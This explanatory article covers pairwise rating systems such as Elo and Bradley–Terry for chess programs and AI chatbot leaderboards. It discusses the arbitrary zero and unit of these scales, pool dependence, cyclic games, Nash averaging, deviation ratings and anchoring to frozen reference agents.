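# Absolute and Relative Ratings of General-Purpose AI Systems

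## What pairwise ratings fix and what they leave open

A rating is a number that sums up how well an agent does against others. The United States Chess Federation adopted the best-known system, Arpad Elo's, in 1960. Since 2023, ratings have also become a standard way to compare general-purpose AI systems, mostly through Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chess games and Arena votes are both pairwise comparisons, which are contests or judgements that show only which of two agents did better, or that they drew. With enough comparisons, a statistician can work out how far apart two agents are. It is less clear whether ability can also be measured on an absolute scale whose zero, unit and order do not depend on which agents took part.

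Chess ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared. In March 2026 the international federation, FIDE, had Magnus Carlsen first among humans at 2840, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Six months later Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gave the program Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which volunteers compile from games between programs. Stockfish would certainly beat Carlsen, but the 1,253-point difference doesn't measure how much stronger it is, because the two lists have no players in common. A smaller problem is that this CCRL list also covers Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. In a post to the Computer Chess Club, Silver wrote that ratings on the SSDF's older list of programs can't be compared with human ratings either,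 because they describe a program's chances against other programs on that list and no human plays there.

### From results to ratings

Elo's system gives each agent a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one agent beats the other. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two systems with equal ratings are equally likely to win a contest. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated system.

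Statisticians know the same model in another form. The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent a positive strength π and sets

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B),

so that A's odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths. Writing π as 10^(R/400) turns one formula into the other. The idea is older than either name: Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a paper on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in 1928, which Bradley and Terry unknowingly repeated in 1952.

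The model assumes only that odds multiply along a chain. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with showing, in 1955, that this rule leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. We can pick any agent as a reference and rate every other agent by the logarithm of its odds against that reference. Because odds multiply, their logarithms add, so the log-odds between any two agents are the difference between their ratings. A different reference would shift all the ratings by the same amount and leave the differences unchanged.

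Ratings can be calculated from results in two ways. Elo's own method updates them after each game. A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the win probability the formula gave beforehand, and K is a constant that sets the size of the steps. With K at 16, a player 100 points ahead gains 5.8 points for a win and loses 10.2 for a defeat, so the gap holds steady if that player wins 64% of the games. This method suits people, whose skill changes over time, but works poorly for a fixed AI model because the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 results between two models and reshuffled their order. When the models were nearly equal, a single ordering often failed to distinguish them, and the ratings became stable only when averaged over about 100 orderings.

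The other way is to find the ratings that make all the results together most probable, so the order of the results doesn't matter. LMSYS's post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site's founders switched to this method because they had the complete history of votes, more than 130,000 by then, and most models do not change after release. Arena still uses this method. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a correction to the Bradley–Terry fit in May 2026 for voters who favoured the answer on the left. The chess volunteers do much the same on a larger scale. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) reports a single computation over 808,907 games among 562 programs.

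In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared Bradley–Terry, which fits its data all at once, with Elo, which updates ratings after each game. On 244,978 Arena match-ups, Bradley–Terry predicted unseen results less well, with an F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy) of 0.82 against Elo's 0.90. They attributed this to models with lopsided records, such as gpt-4-turbo with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, whose strength Bradley–Terry overestimated.

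### The zero and the unit are conventions

Suppose A beats B 64% of the time. The odds are 0.64 to 0.36, or 1.78 to 1, which puts A 400 × log₁₀(1.78) ≈ 100 Elo points above B. Ratings of 1500 and 1400 predict this result, but so do ratings of 0 and −100, and no further games between A and B could distinguish the two pairs.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) show in *Polyrating* that AI leaderboard ratings fitted separately for each task can't be compared across tasks. If one set of votes yields ratings for coding and another yields ratings for Chinese, someone could add 40 points to every coding rating without making the fit any worse, so it means nothing that a model scores higher on one list than on the other. Their own system produces comparable ratings by fitting all tasks together, with a prior (an assumption built in before the data) that pulls each model's task-specific adjustments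 towards zero. The votes still carry no information about the offset between tasks. It comes from the prior, which in effect assumes that the average model is equally good at every task.

The CCRL chess lists show that pairwise ratings fix the gaps between programs but not their absolute level. On the Fischer Random list, Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 and Reckless 0.9.0 is rated 4101. On the list for Chess324, another shuffled variant, they are rated 3829 and 3822. The programs are within eight points of each other on both lists, but both are about 270 points lower on the Chess324 list, which a tester had recently restarted. The drop is not evidence that either program plays worse at Chess324.

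Operators set the zero in several ways. Under game-by-game Elo, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, provided both have the same K, so the average rating of a closed pool stays at its starting value. Boubdir and colleagues started their models at 1400. The *FAQ* of the chess site Lichess gives a starting value of 1500 and warns that ratings from different systems cannot be compared. Operators who fit all results at once often fix the rating of one model instead. The leaderboard script *elo calculation* sets llama-13b to 800, and another, *show result*, sets gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 to 1000. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses a less arbitrary reference point for the board game Hex, setting perfect play to zero.

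The 400 and the 10 in the formula are both conventions. Dekoninck and colleagues define strength as exp(R/400), which replaces the 10 with e (about 2.72), so a 400-point lead means odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The same 64% record for A against B is a gap of 100 points with base 10, 230 points with base e, and 0.58 logits if the natural logarithm of the odds is used without the factor of 400. The logit is the usual unit in item response theory, which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks together.

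### Joining two pools

A pool is the set of agents whose comparisons go into a set of ratings. Suppose A and B form one pool, C and D form another, and A beats B 64% of the time, as C does D. If each pool has an average of 1450, A and C are both rated 1500, but this match depends on an arbitrary choice of starting value. Adding 1,000 points to both C and D would not change the probability that the ratings give to any recorded result.

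Now B plays C and wins 76% of the games. Those odds, about 3.2 to 1, place C 200 points below B, and D moves down with C.

| Agent | Ratings from separate pools | Ratings after B meets C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1500 |
| B | 1400 | 1400 |
| C | 1500 | 1200 |
| D | 1400 | 1100 |

The joint ratings also predict results for pairs that have never been compared. A should beat C about 85% of the time and D about 91%. The same constant can still be added to all four ratings without changing any prediction.

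When a single bridge connects the two pools, any error in the estimated gap carries into every comparison between them, however many thousands of games each pool has played internally. If the 76% comes from 100 games, the 95% margin of error on that gap is roughly 80 points either way.

LMSYS, which founded Arena, ran into a version of this problem in 2023, when the March version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1201 and the June version only 1152. Arena had retired the March version, so users had never compared it with later models. LMSYS listed this as one possible explanation for the gap, along with a change in the users and a real preference for the older model. It then brought back the March version so that users could compare the two directly.

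*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, and argues that such removals can violate the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry fit. Arena keeps old battles in its computation, including those between a current model and a retired one, because they help estimate the current model's strength. This preserves existing comparisons but cannot add any between a retired model and models that arrived after its retirement.

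### When no finite gap fits

Even many games between two groups of systems can't determine the gap between their ratings if one group wins them all. Suppose B wins all ten of its games against C. The probability of this result would be 39% if the true gap were 400 points, 91% at 800 points and 99% at 1,200. The fit keeps improving as the gap widens, so there is no best estimate. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) describes the same problem for an agent that has never lost, whose fitted score would be infinite. However, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) uses graph theory to give a complete analysis of an experiment even when some of its ratings diverge to infinity.

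Zermelo, and later Lester Ford in 1957, found the exact condition for pairwise results to give finite ratings. However the agents are divided into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has beaten at least once. The ratings are unique, once a convention sets the zero, if and only if one can follow the arrows from any agent to any other. The convention can set to zero the average rating, a single agent's rating, or any weighted sum of the ratings whose weights do not add up to zero. If the weights do add up to zero, the sum stays the same when all the ratings shift by the same amount, so it cannot fix the zero. A joint list of humans and modern chess programs would fail the condition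 if no human had ever beaten or drawn with a program.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the range of ability widens. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that, in at least one pair that meets, one agent never beats the other. For n agents, with at least L games between every two that meet and the strongest agent κ times as strong as the weakest, this chance is at most n(n − 1) × (κ/(1 + κ))^L. With ten agents, bringing the bound below 1% takes 96 games per pair across a range of 400 points and 916 across 800 points. The bound is conservative, since ratings can still be fitted with some one-sided pairs as long as the arrows connect by other routes.

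Lopsided games also provide little information even when they produce an occasional upset. In Bong and Rinaldo's analysis, the information one game adds about a rating gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger side's chance of winning. That is 0.25 for an even match, 0.083 at 400 points and about 0.001 at 1,200 points, where the weaker side wins one game in a thousand. Agents far apart in ability are therefore better compared through a chain of intermediates. Measuring a 1,200-point gap directly takes about nine times as many games as measuring it equally well through two intermediates spaced 400 points apart. Chess testers routinely pair engines of similar strength. Stockfish 18, for example, played its 5,897 Fischer Random games against opponents who were on average only 45 points weaker.

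With the chain, the estimate of a long gap depends on odds multiplying at every step, which may not hold between humans and programs. In a forum thread, *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, one poster suggests converting a CCRL rating to a FIDE rating by multiplying it by 0.70 and adding 840. The 840 is a guess at the offset between the lists, while the 0.70 is a guess at the difference in units, making 100 points among programs worth only 70 among people. Both lists aim at the 400-point convention, so if one Bradley–Terry model covered everybody, the multiplier would be 1. This is only a hobbyist's rule, and the poster warned against extrapolating beyond the range of the data, but it suggests that a shift alone may not be enough to join the two lists.

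### What kind of scale a rating is

Temperature is the usual example of how scales differ in the comparisons they allow. "Cold, mild, hot" is an ordinal scale, on which only order has meaning. Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences also have meaning, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Kelvin is a ratio scale, on which ratios also have meaning because it starts from the lowest possible temperature.

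Elo ratings form an interval scale at best, and only within a connected pool of agents whose results fit the Elo model. Rating gaps can be compared with each other, but calling an agent rated 1500 about 7% better than one rated 1400 is meaningless, because the same two agents could just as well be rated 0 and −100.

Bradley–Terry strengths form a ratio scale of winning odds. If A's strength is 1.78 times B's, A wins 1.78 games for each one it loses to B. Multiplying all the strengths by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so their overall scale is arbitrary. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) fixes it by making the strengths add up to one. The results don't show that A is 1.78 times as able as B, because the ratio depends on the form of the contest as well as on the agents. If A and B play best-of-three matches instead of single games, with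 their abilities unchanged, A wins 70% of the matches, the ratio of strengths rises to 2.4, and the Elo gap grows from 100 points to 151.

### Four meanings of "absolute"

People who ask for an absolute rating may want any of four things, and a method can deliver one of them without the rest.

They may want a fixed zero, so that a given rating means the same level of ability on every list. Fixing llama-13b's rating at 800 partly achieves this, but only for lists that include llama-13b and where it has enough varied results to link the other systems' ratings to its own.

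Or they may want a fixed unit, so that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale and on every list. The 400-point convention fixes how points translate into odds in one kind of contest, but the best-of-three matches show that this doesn't fix how much ability a point represents.

A third desirable property is that the rating gap between A and B should not change when other agents join or leave the pool. Apart from sampling error, this holds if odds multiply exactly, meaning that A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C. Extra opponents then only make the estimate more precise. If odds do not multiply exactly, the fitted gap is a compromise among all the results, and a change of opponents can alter it, even if the new opponents are copies of agents already in the pool.

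The last is a single order of all agents, in which any two are either equal or one is better, and if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Every set of ratings has this form, because numbers can always be sorted. Daynauth and colleagues point out that human votes contain cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that ranking algorithms still return a consistent ranking. A consistent leaderboard is therefore no evidence that its agents have a single order.

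## The view that ratings describe a population

If a rating depends on who else took part, perhaps it is not a property of the agent. On this view, a rating describes an agent's place in one pool, as a percentile describes a student's place in one class, and there is no further fact about how good the agent is. The best argument for this view comes from cyclic contests, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

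### Ten rocks

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) identifies two faults in Elo. Elo ratings can't predict who will win in a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, and adding copies of one agent to the population inflates the rating of any agent that beats it.

Three agents are enough to show both faults. One always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors. Each wins one of its two games, so all three average 1/2 and get the same Elo rating. The formula then gives every pair even odds, although paper beats rock every time.

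Now nine more rocks join. Each of the twelve agents plays the other eleven once, and a draw between two rocks counts as half a win.

| Agent | Average score with one of each | Average score with ten rocks | Fitted rating with ten rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 10/11 | +384 |
| Scissors | 1/2 | 1/11 | −384 |

No agent has changed how it plays, but paper now leads scissors by 768 points. The Bradley–Terry fit predicts that paper will beat scissors 99% of the time, but it always loses. If the newcomers had been papers, scissors would have ranked first, so whoever chooses the pool can determine which agent ranks first.

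*Re-evaluating Evaluation* explains this by showing that an Elo rating is essentially an agent's average log-odds over the pool. Any table of log-odds splits into a transitive part, which one rating per agent can reproduce, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's advantages over some opponents cancel its disadvantages against others. Elo discards the cyclic part, so its predictions are right only if that part is zero, that is, if odds multiply along every chain of agents.

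Go programs can break this rule too. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three pairings. The paper's extended model, multidimensional Elo, gives each agent i two more numbers, a and b, and adds a_i b_j − b_i a_j to its log-odds against agent j. This model predicted the right favorite in all three pairings. However, the extra numbers don't put the agents in any order, so the model predicts better but no longer rates agents on a single scale.

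### Nash averaging

The same paper proposes Nash averaging to deal with copies. Nash averaging replaces the plain average over the pool with a weighted average whose weights are computed from the results.

1. Put the results in a table A, where A_ij is the log-odds that agent i beats agent j.
2. Imagine two people who each choose an agent to enter in a contest, or a set of probabilities for choosing one. Each wants the highest expected log-odds against the other's choice.
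3. Find a Nash equilibrium, which here means a set of probabilities p that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads the probability most evenly. There is only one of these.
4. Rate each agent by its expected log-odds against that mixture, r_i = Σ_j A_ij p_j.

Suppose that rock, paper and scissors each win 99% of the time against the agent they beat, which is a log-odds of 4.6. With one of each, the equilibrium gives each agent a probability of 1/3, and every rating is zero. With ten rocks, one paper and one scissors, the equilibrium divides the 1/3 for rock equally among the ten rocks, giving each 1/30, and every rating is still zero. A plain average over the twelve agents would give paper a rating of 3.45.

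Under Nash averaging, adding copies of an agent does not change the ratings, but adding a new kind of agent can. If the pool holds only rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so paper gets 0 and rock gets −4.6. When scissors joins, all three get 0, so rock's rating rises by 4.6 even though rock has not improved. In a pool with no cycles, all the weight falls on the best agent. Each rating is then the agent's log-odds of beating the best agent, and a new best agent lowers every other rating by the same amount. A small change in the results can also shift the equilibrium abruptly, although the old mixture remains almost unbeatable.

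The method also works for tasks, with one person choosing agents and the other choosing tasks on which agents do badly. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, and the human player tied for first place with the best programs. The paper interpreted this to mean that the collection leaned towards games that the programs of the time played well. A later critique is that the method rates agents mainly on the hardest tasks.

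### Comparing whole populations

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, went further and called the performance of an individual agent "meaningless" in a cyclic game, because every win against one agent comes with a loss against another. They measure populations instead. Let P and Q be two populations, and let A_ij be the result when agent i from P meets agent j from Q. If each side chooses its agents with the best possible probabilities, p for P and q for Q, the relative population performance is

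v(P, Q) = Σ_i Σ_j A_ij p_i q_j.

For example, P holds rock and paper, while Q holds rock, paper and scissors. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. P does best by playing rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, and Q does best by playing paper two-thirds of the time and scissors a third. P is at a disadvantage because it lacks scissors, and its expected score is −1/3. Giving P another nine rocks would not change this score.

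There can be more than one equilibrium, but they all give the same value of v. If there are no cycles, v measures how the best agent in P performs against the best in Q. Adding agents to P can never lower P's performance against any other population, whereas an agent's Elo rating can fall when the pool grows.

The measure still describes a pair of populations, and its zero means only that the two are equal. It can also miss differences between them. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two rock-paper-scissors populations, one whose agents win only slightly more often than they lose and another whose agents win almost every time. The relative performance is zero, but the second population would score much higher against an opponent that only played rock. They also warn that an agent that appears dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet. Testing against a finite pool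 can't rule this out without further assumptions about the game.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging applies only to two-player contests in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arena is more naturally a three-player game, in which two models compete and a third player chooses the prompt. Such games can have many Nash equilibria that imply different ratings, and there is no obvious way to choose among them.

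They use a weaker kind of equilibrium. Imagine a referee who draws one choice for every player at random from a known distribution σ. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. The rating of a choice a′ is what a player would gain by switching to it permanently:

r(a′) = Σ_a σ(a) [G(a′, others) − G(a)],

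where G is the player's payoff and "others" means the choices that the referee drew for everyone else. The algorithm looks for the distribution that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. It fixes the ratings of the choices that sit at that maximum, repeats the calculation for the rest, and stops when every choice has a rating. Each round is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, and the ratings are unique even when the distribution isn't.

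Copies don't change deviation ratings because a copy always offers the same gain as the original. The referee can divide probability between the two without changing which gains are possible. For two players with opposed interests, deviation ratings differ from Nash averages only by a constant.

Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes and a penalty for matching the opponent, using populations of agents that mixed the three moves. A plain average ranked rock first in a balanced population, but scissors first when most agents played mostly paper. Deviation ratings tied all the agents in both cases. But when no agent in the population played scissors most of the time, the cycle disappeared and paper became dominant. Deviation ratings therefore depend on which kinds of agents are present, but not on how many there are of each kind.

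They also rated language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using data from August 2024. The task player in their game favored tasks that separated the two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place because each was strong on a different task, whereas Elo gave them different ratings. The tie reasonably describes four specialists, but the scale is no use for tracking progress, because no deviation rating can exceed zero. Tables from 2024 and 2026 would have the same ceiling, however much the models had improved.

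### Subjective and objective fitness

Researchers studying coevolution ran into this problem earlier. Coevolutionary algorithms breed solutions by testing them against one another, with no fixed standard. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) distinguishes an agent's subjective fitness (how well it does against its current rivals) from its objective fitness (its quality in general). Breeding selects for subjective fitness, though the aim is objective fitness. So each generation may beat the one before it even though the third is no better than the first.

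Researchers study the difference with "number games", in which they set objective fitness themselves. An agent's subjective fitness is the share of a sample of opponents whose objective fitness is lower than its own. An agent with an objective fitness of 50 has a subjective fitness of 1 against opponents at 10, 20, 30 and 40. If those opponents improve to 60, 70, 80 and 90, its subjective fitness falls to 0, although its objective fitness is still 50.

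In a real game nobody knows the objective number. Richter describes a tournament in which one of five players wins all four of its games, and notes that the result doesn't show whether the winner was strong or the others were weak. He suggests approximating objective fitness with an Elo rating or an average score over many tournaments. Both reduce the effect of luck, but they still come from games against the same kinds of opponent. If all five players are weak, more tournaments among them won't reveal it.

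In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define an agent's absolute performance as its worst result against any possible opponent, so the definition doesn't depend on a particular pool. This measure is close to exploitability, the amount an agent loses, compared with optimal play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. But an evaluator has only a finite set of opponents, and if they are too similar, none of them may expose the agent's weakness. Garnelo and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators need opponents with diverse strategies, which means the estimate still depends on the choice of pool.

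### How cyclic are real games?

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. In chess, a beginner doesn't beat a grandmaster by having the right style. If most games are like chess, the view applies mainly to small differences in skill.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) make this case in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, where they propose that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how much the strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrows towards both the best and the worst play.

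They tested this on nine games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Go on a 3×3 board and StarCraft II. For most games they made about 1,000 agents by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, and added some that tried to lose. They sorted the agents into clusters. The agents in the equilibrium mixture for the whole pool formed the top cluster, those in the equilibrium for the remaining agents formed the next, and so on. If there are no cycles, every agent gets its own cluster, so a large cluster indicates cycling. In all the real games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the weakest and strongest agents.

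The evidence has some gaps. Tic-Tac-Toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so 1,000 agents are a tiny sample. Czarnecki and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure doesn't sample evenly. The StarCraft agents came from a training system built to deal with cycles. The ordering also holds between clusters, not individuals, so an agent in a lower cluster may beat one in a higher one.

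The paper also proves that very long cycles exist, including one in Go with at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player uses its stones to spell out a code for its own identity, reads the opponent's code, and then wins or deliberately loses according to a prearranged table. Nobody plays like this, and such strategies are weak, so the cycle barely affects the ratings of serious players. Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide a fixed budget among several areas, is a more important exception because its clusters keep growing as skill rises. The spinning top is therefore a pattern in games that people play for enjoyment, and it needn't hold for every contest between agents.

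### Cycles among language models

Human voters or other models can compare language models, and recent work has looked for cycles in both kinds of judgement. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from 20 models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests. Its preferences were inconsistent on 4% of instructions for three models far apart in strength and on 8% for three similar models. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was inconsistent on 21–23% of instructions whether the models were similar or not, mostly because the order of the answers swayed it.

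When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models, but the odds didn't quite multiply. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. Multiplying the odds would give GPT-4-Turbo the same 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72% of the time. Small departures like this changed rankings based on a single opponent. AlpacaEval scores each model by its win rate against one fixed baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same position in every ranking.

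Human votes also contain cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports one in an Arena dataset among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, three small models from 2023. One model in the dataset still beat every other, so the cycle didn't affect first place. This fits the spinning top, though a single cycle in observed vote shares could be chance. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested for chance and found more cycling in Arena votes than sampling noise would produce, so no set of scores with one score per model can fit the voters' preferences exactly.

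Xing's explanation is that voters notice some differences more easily than others. This can reverse a ranking even when every majority is correct. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and voters prefer A to B 51% of the time, B to C 80% and A to C only 55%, because A's advantage over C is hard to see. With only A and B in the pool, A is 7 Elo points ahead. If C joins and every pair receives the same number of votes, B moves 56 points ahead of A. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether C takes part, even though A wins both its match-ups and so there is no cycle.

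Cycles can also come from combining several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used results on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from HELM, a collection of language-model evaluations. It compared models in pairs, counting as better the one that won on the majority of measures such as accuracy, speed and length. Cycles were widespread, including one among GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Qwen1.5-14B. The measurements can be consistent in this case, because the cycle comes from settling each pair by majority. The same can happen when voting methods combine results across tasks.

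### Can comparisons recover accuracy?

If ratings described only the pool, we would not expect them to agree with a measure that involves no opponents. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this on five benchmarks with known answers, ranking 10 to 27 models on each. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write out their answers. A judge model compared two answers to the same question, without being shown the correct answer, and chose the one it was more confident was right. Remeli and Hardt then converted these choices into ratings with a Bradley–Terry fit and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

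The table gives Kendall's τ for each of the five judges. The coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3 | phi-4 | gemma-3-27b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
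| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

On every benchmark except SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b put only 6–9% of pairs in the wrong order. On SimpleQA it misordered about a fifth of them, which is still good for a judge that could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. With phi-4 and gemma-3-27b as judges, the ranking on SimpleQA was not much better than chance. Comparisons don't always beat simpler methods. When o3 marked each SimpleQA answer as right or wrong, again without seeing the correct answer, τ was 0.96, higher than the 0.82 from its comparisons. For gpt-oss-20b, comparing did better than marking, with a τ of 0.56 against 0.24.

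The agreement is surprising because in about 58% of pairs both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. Even when Remeli and Hardt used only those pairs, τ averaged 0.68. One reason is that weaker models often keep repeating themselves after their final answer. Adding such repetition to an answer cut its chance of being chosen from 65% to 29% when both answers were equally correct, but had no clear effect when only one was right. The judges were partly penalizing a symptom of weakness, which a developer could remove without making a model more accurate. The experiment didn't test models trained to win comparisons.

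It also did not add copies to the pool. Remeli and Hardt did vary the pool on GSM8K by restoring models they had left out for having nearly equal accuracy. This raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82. The choice of rating method made a larger difference. The average τ across the benchmarks was 0.79 for Bradley–Terry and 0.72 for game-by-game Elo. However, Daynauth and colleagues had found Elo better at predicting Arena votes.

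These results count against the strongest form of the view. At least where questions have right answers and the judge is competent, comparisons mostly recover an order that exists without any opponents, though not the level of performance. If every model in the pool failed almost every question, the fit would still put one of them first, and readers could not tell from its rating that it had failed.

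## The view that reference agents can hold the scale still

The practical remedy for ratings that depend on the pool is to keep some agents fixed and rate all the others against them. An anchor is an agent, task or standard whose value people fix by decision so that they can measure others against it. Defenders of this view accept that comparisons reveal only differences, but they hold that a difference from something that never changes is worth knowing. If a developer's models beat the same frozen program 70% of the time one year and 90% the next, the developer has made progress at that contest, regardless of which other agents have joined the leaderboard.

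### What one anchor fixes, and what two fix

A single anchor model fixes the scale's zero point. Arena's researchers used one in a 2024 paper, whereas Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, make the scores average zero. Suppose 69 models average zero and a new model joins, 300 points above that average. Making the scores average zero again lowers each of the 69 existing ratings by about 4 points, while using one of those models as the anchor leaves them unchanged.

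Ameli and colleagues also note that the unit of the scale is arbitrary. Some models of pairwise comparison give each agent an average level and a spread, because performance varies from one occasion to the next. Doubling every level and every spread leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, so the results can't determine the unit either. A second anchor fixes the unit, because the gap between two agents with agreed ratings defines the size of a point. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score computed from many benchmarks, uses two models in this way.

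Two anchors give two rating lists the same unit throughout only if both lists use the same curve to relate ability to results. Suppose A is 100 points above B in single games, and a stronger agent, C, is 400 points above B. In best-of-three matches, these gaps grow to 151 and 649. Fixing A and B at their single-game ratings shrinks the match scale by about a third and restores their 100-point gap. But C is then 430 points above B instead of 400, so the two scales still differ beyond the anchors.

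Neither kind of anchoring shows whether the order would hold against other opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors pools from the previous section, even with rock pinned at 1000 and paper at 1384, scissors would rank last in a pool with ten rocks and first in a pool with ten papers.

| Agent | Rating with ten rocks | Rating with ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rock (anchor) | 1000 | 1000 |
| Paper (anchor) | 1384 | 1384 |
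| Scissors | 616 | 1768 |

The fitted gap between rock and paper is 384 points in both pools. An operator who checked the anchors would therefore find nothing wrong, even though scissors has gained 1,152 points and moved from last place to first.

### Frozen opponents

The simplest way to keep the pool from changing is to freeze all of it. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoids to play two-a-side football. They couldn't compare the players with people, because nobody has a natural way to control a body with 56 moving joints. Instead they made 13 evaluation agents with different skill levels and styles, and kept them out of training so that the players couldn't learn to exploit them.

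At regular intervals, each of the 16 players in training played 64 matches against the 13 frozen opponents and received an Elo rating. Within the training loop, Liu and colleagues ranked the players by Nash averaging, which compares them only with one another and so can't show whether they are all improving. Matches against the frozen opponents could show this, but not for the whole six-week run, because the best player decisively beat all 13 after about two weeks. Its rating kept rising more slowly for the other four weeks, but by then it mostly reflected how often the player made mistakes against opponents it could already beat.

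Diplomacy is a harder case, because seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and do best by cooperating with some of their rivals. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied the version without conversation in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They chose eight baseline agents and tested each new agent in 1,000 games. For each game they drew all seven players at random from the eight baselines and the new agent, and they kept only games that included the new agent. They tested each new agent separately, so that none could change the opposition another faced.

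They had two reasons for not simply matching new agents against old ones. First, an agent trained to exploit imitators of human play may do very well against them and less well against other opponents. Second, in earlier work, two equally well-trained agents could each look very weak when playing among copies of the other, because they had learned incompatible ways of cooperating.

Bakhtin and colleagues also entered four of their agents in a tournament with 62 people, which tests whether results against frozen opponents carry over to others. Each agent played 50 games, always against six humans. A player as good as its rivals would score about 14% on average.

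| Agent | Average score among frozen agents | Average score among humans |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
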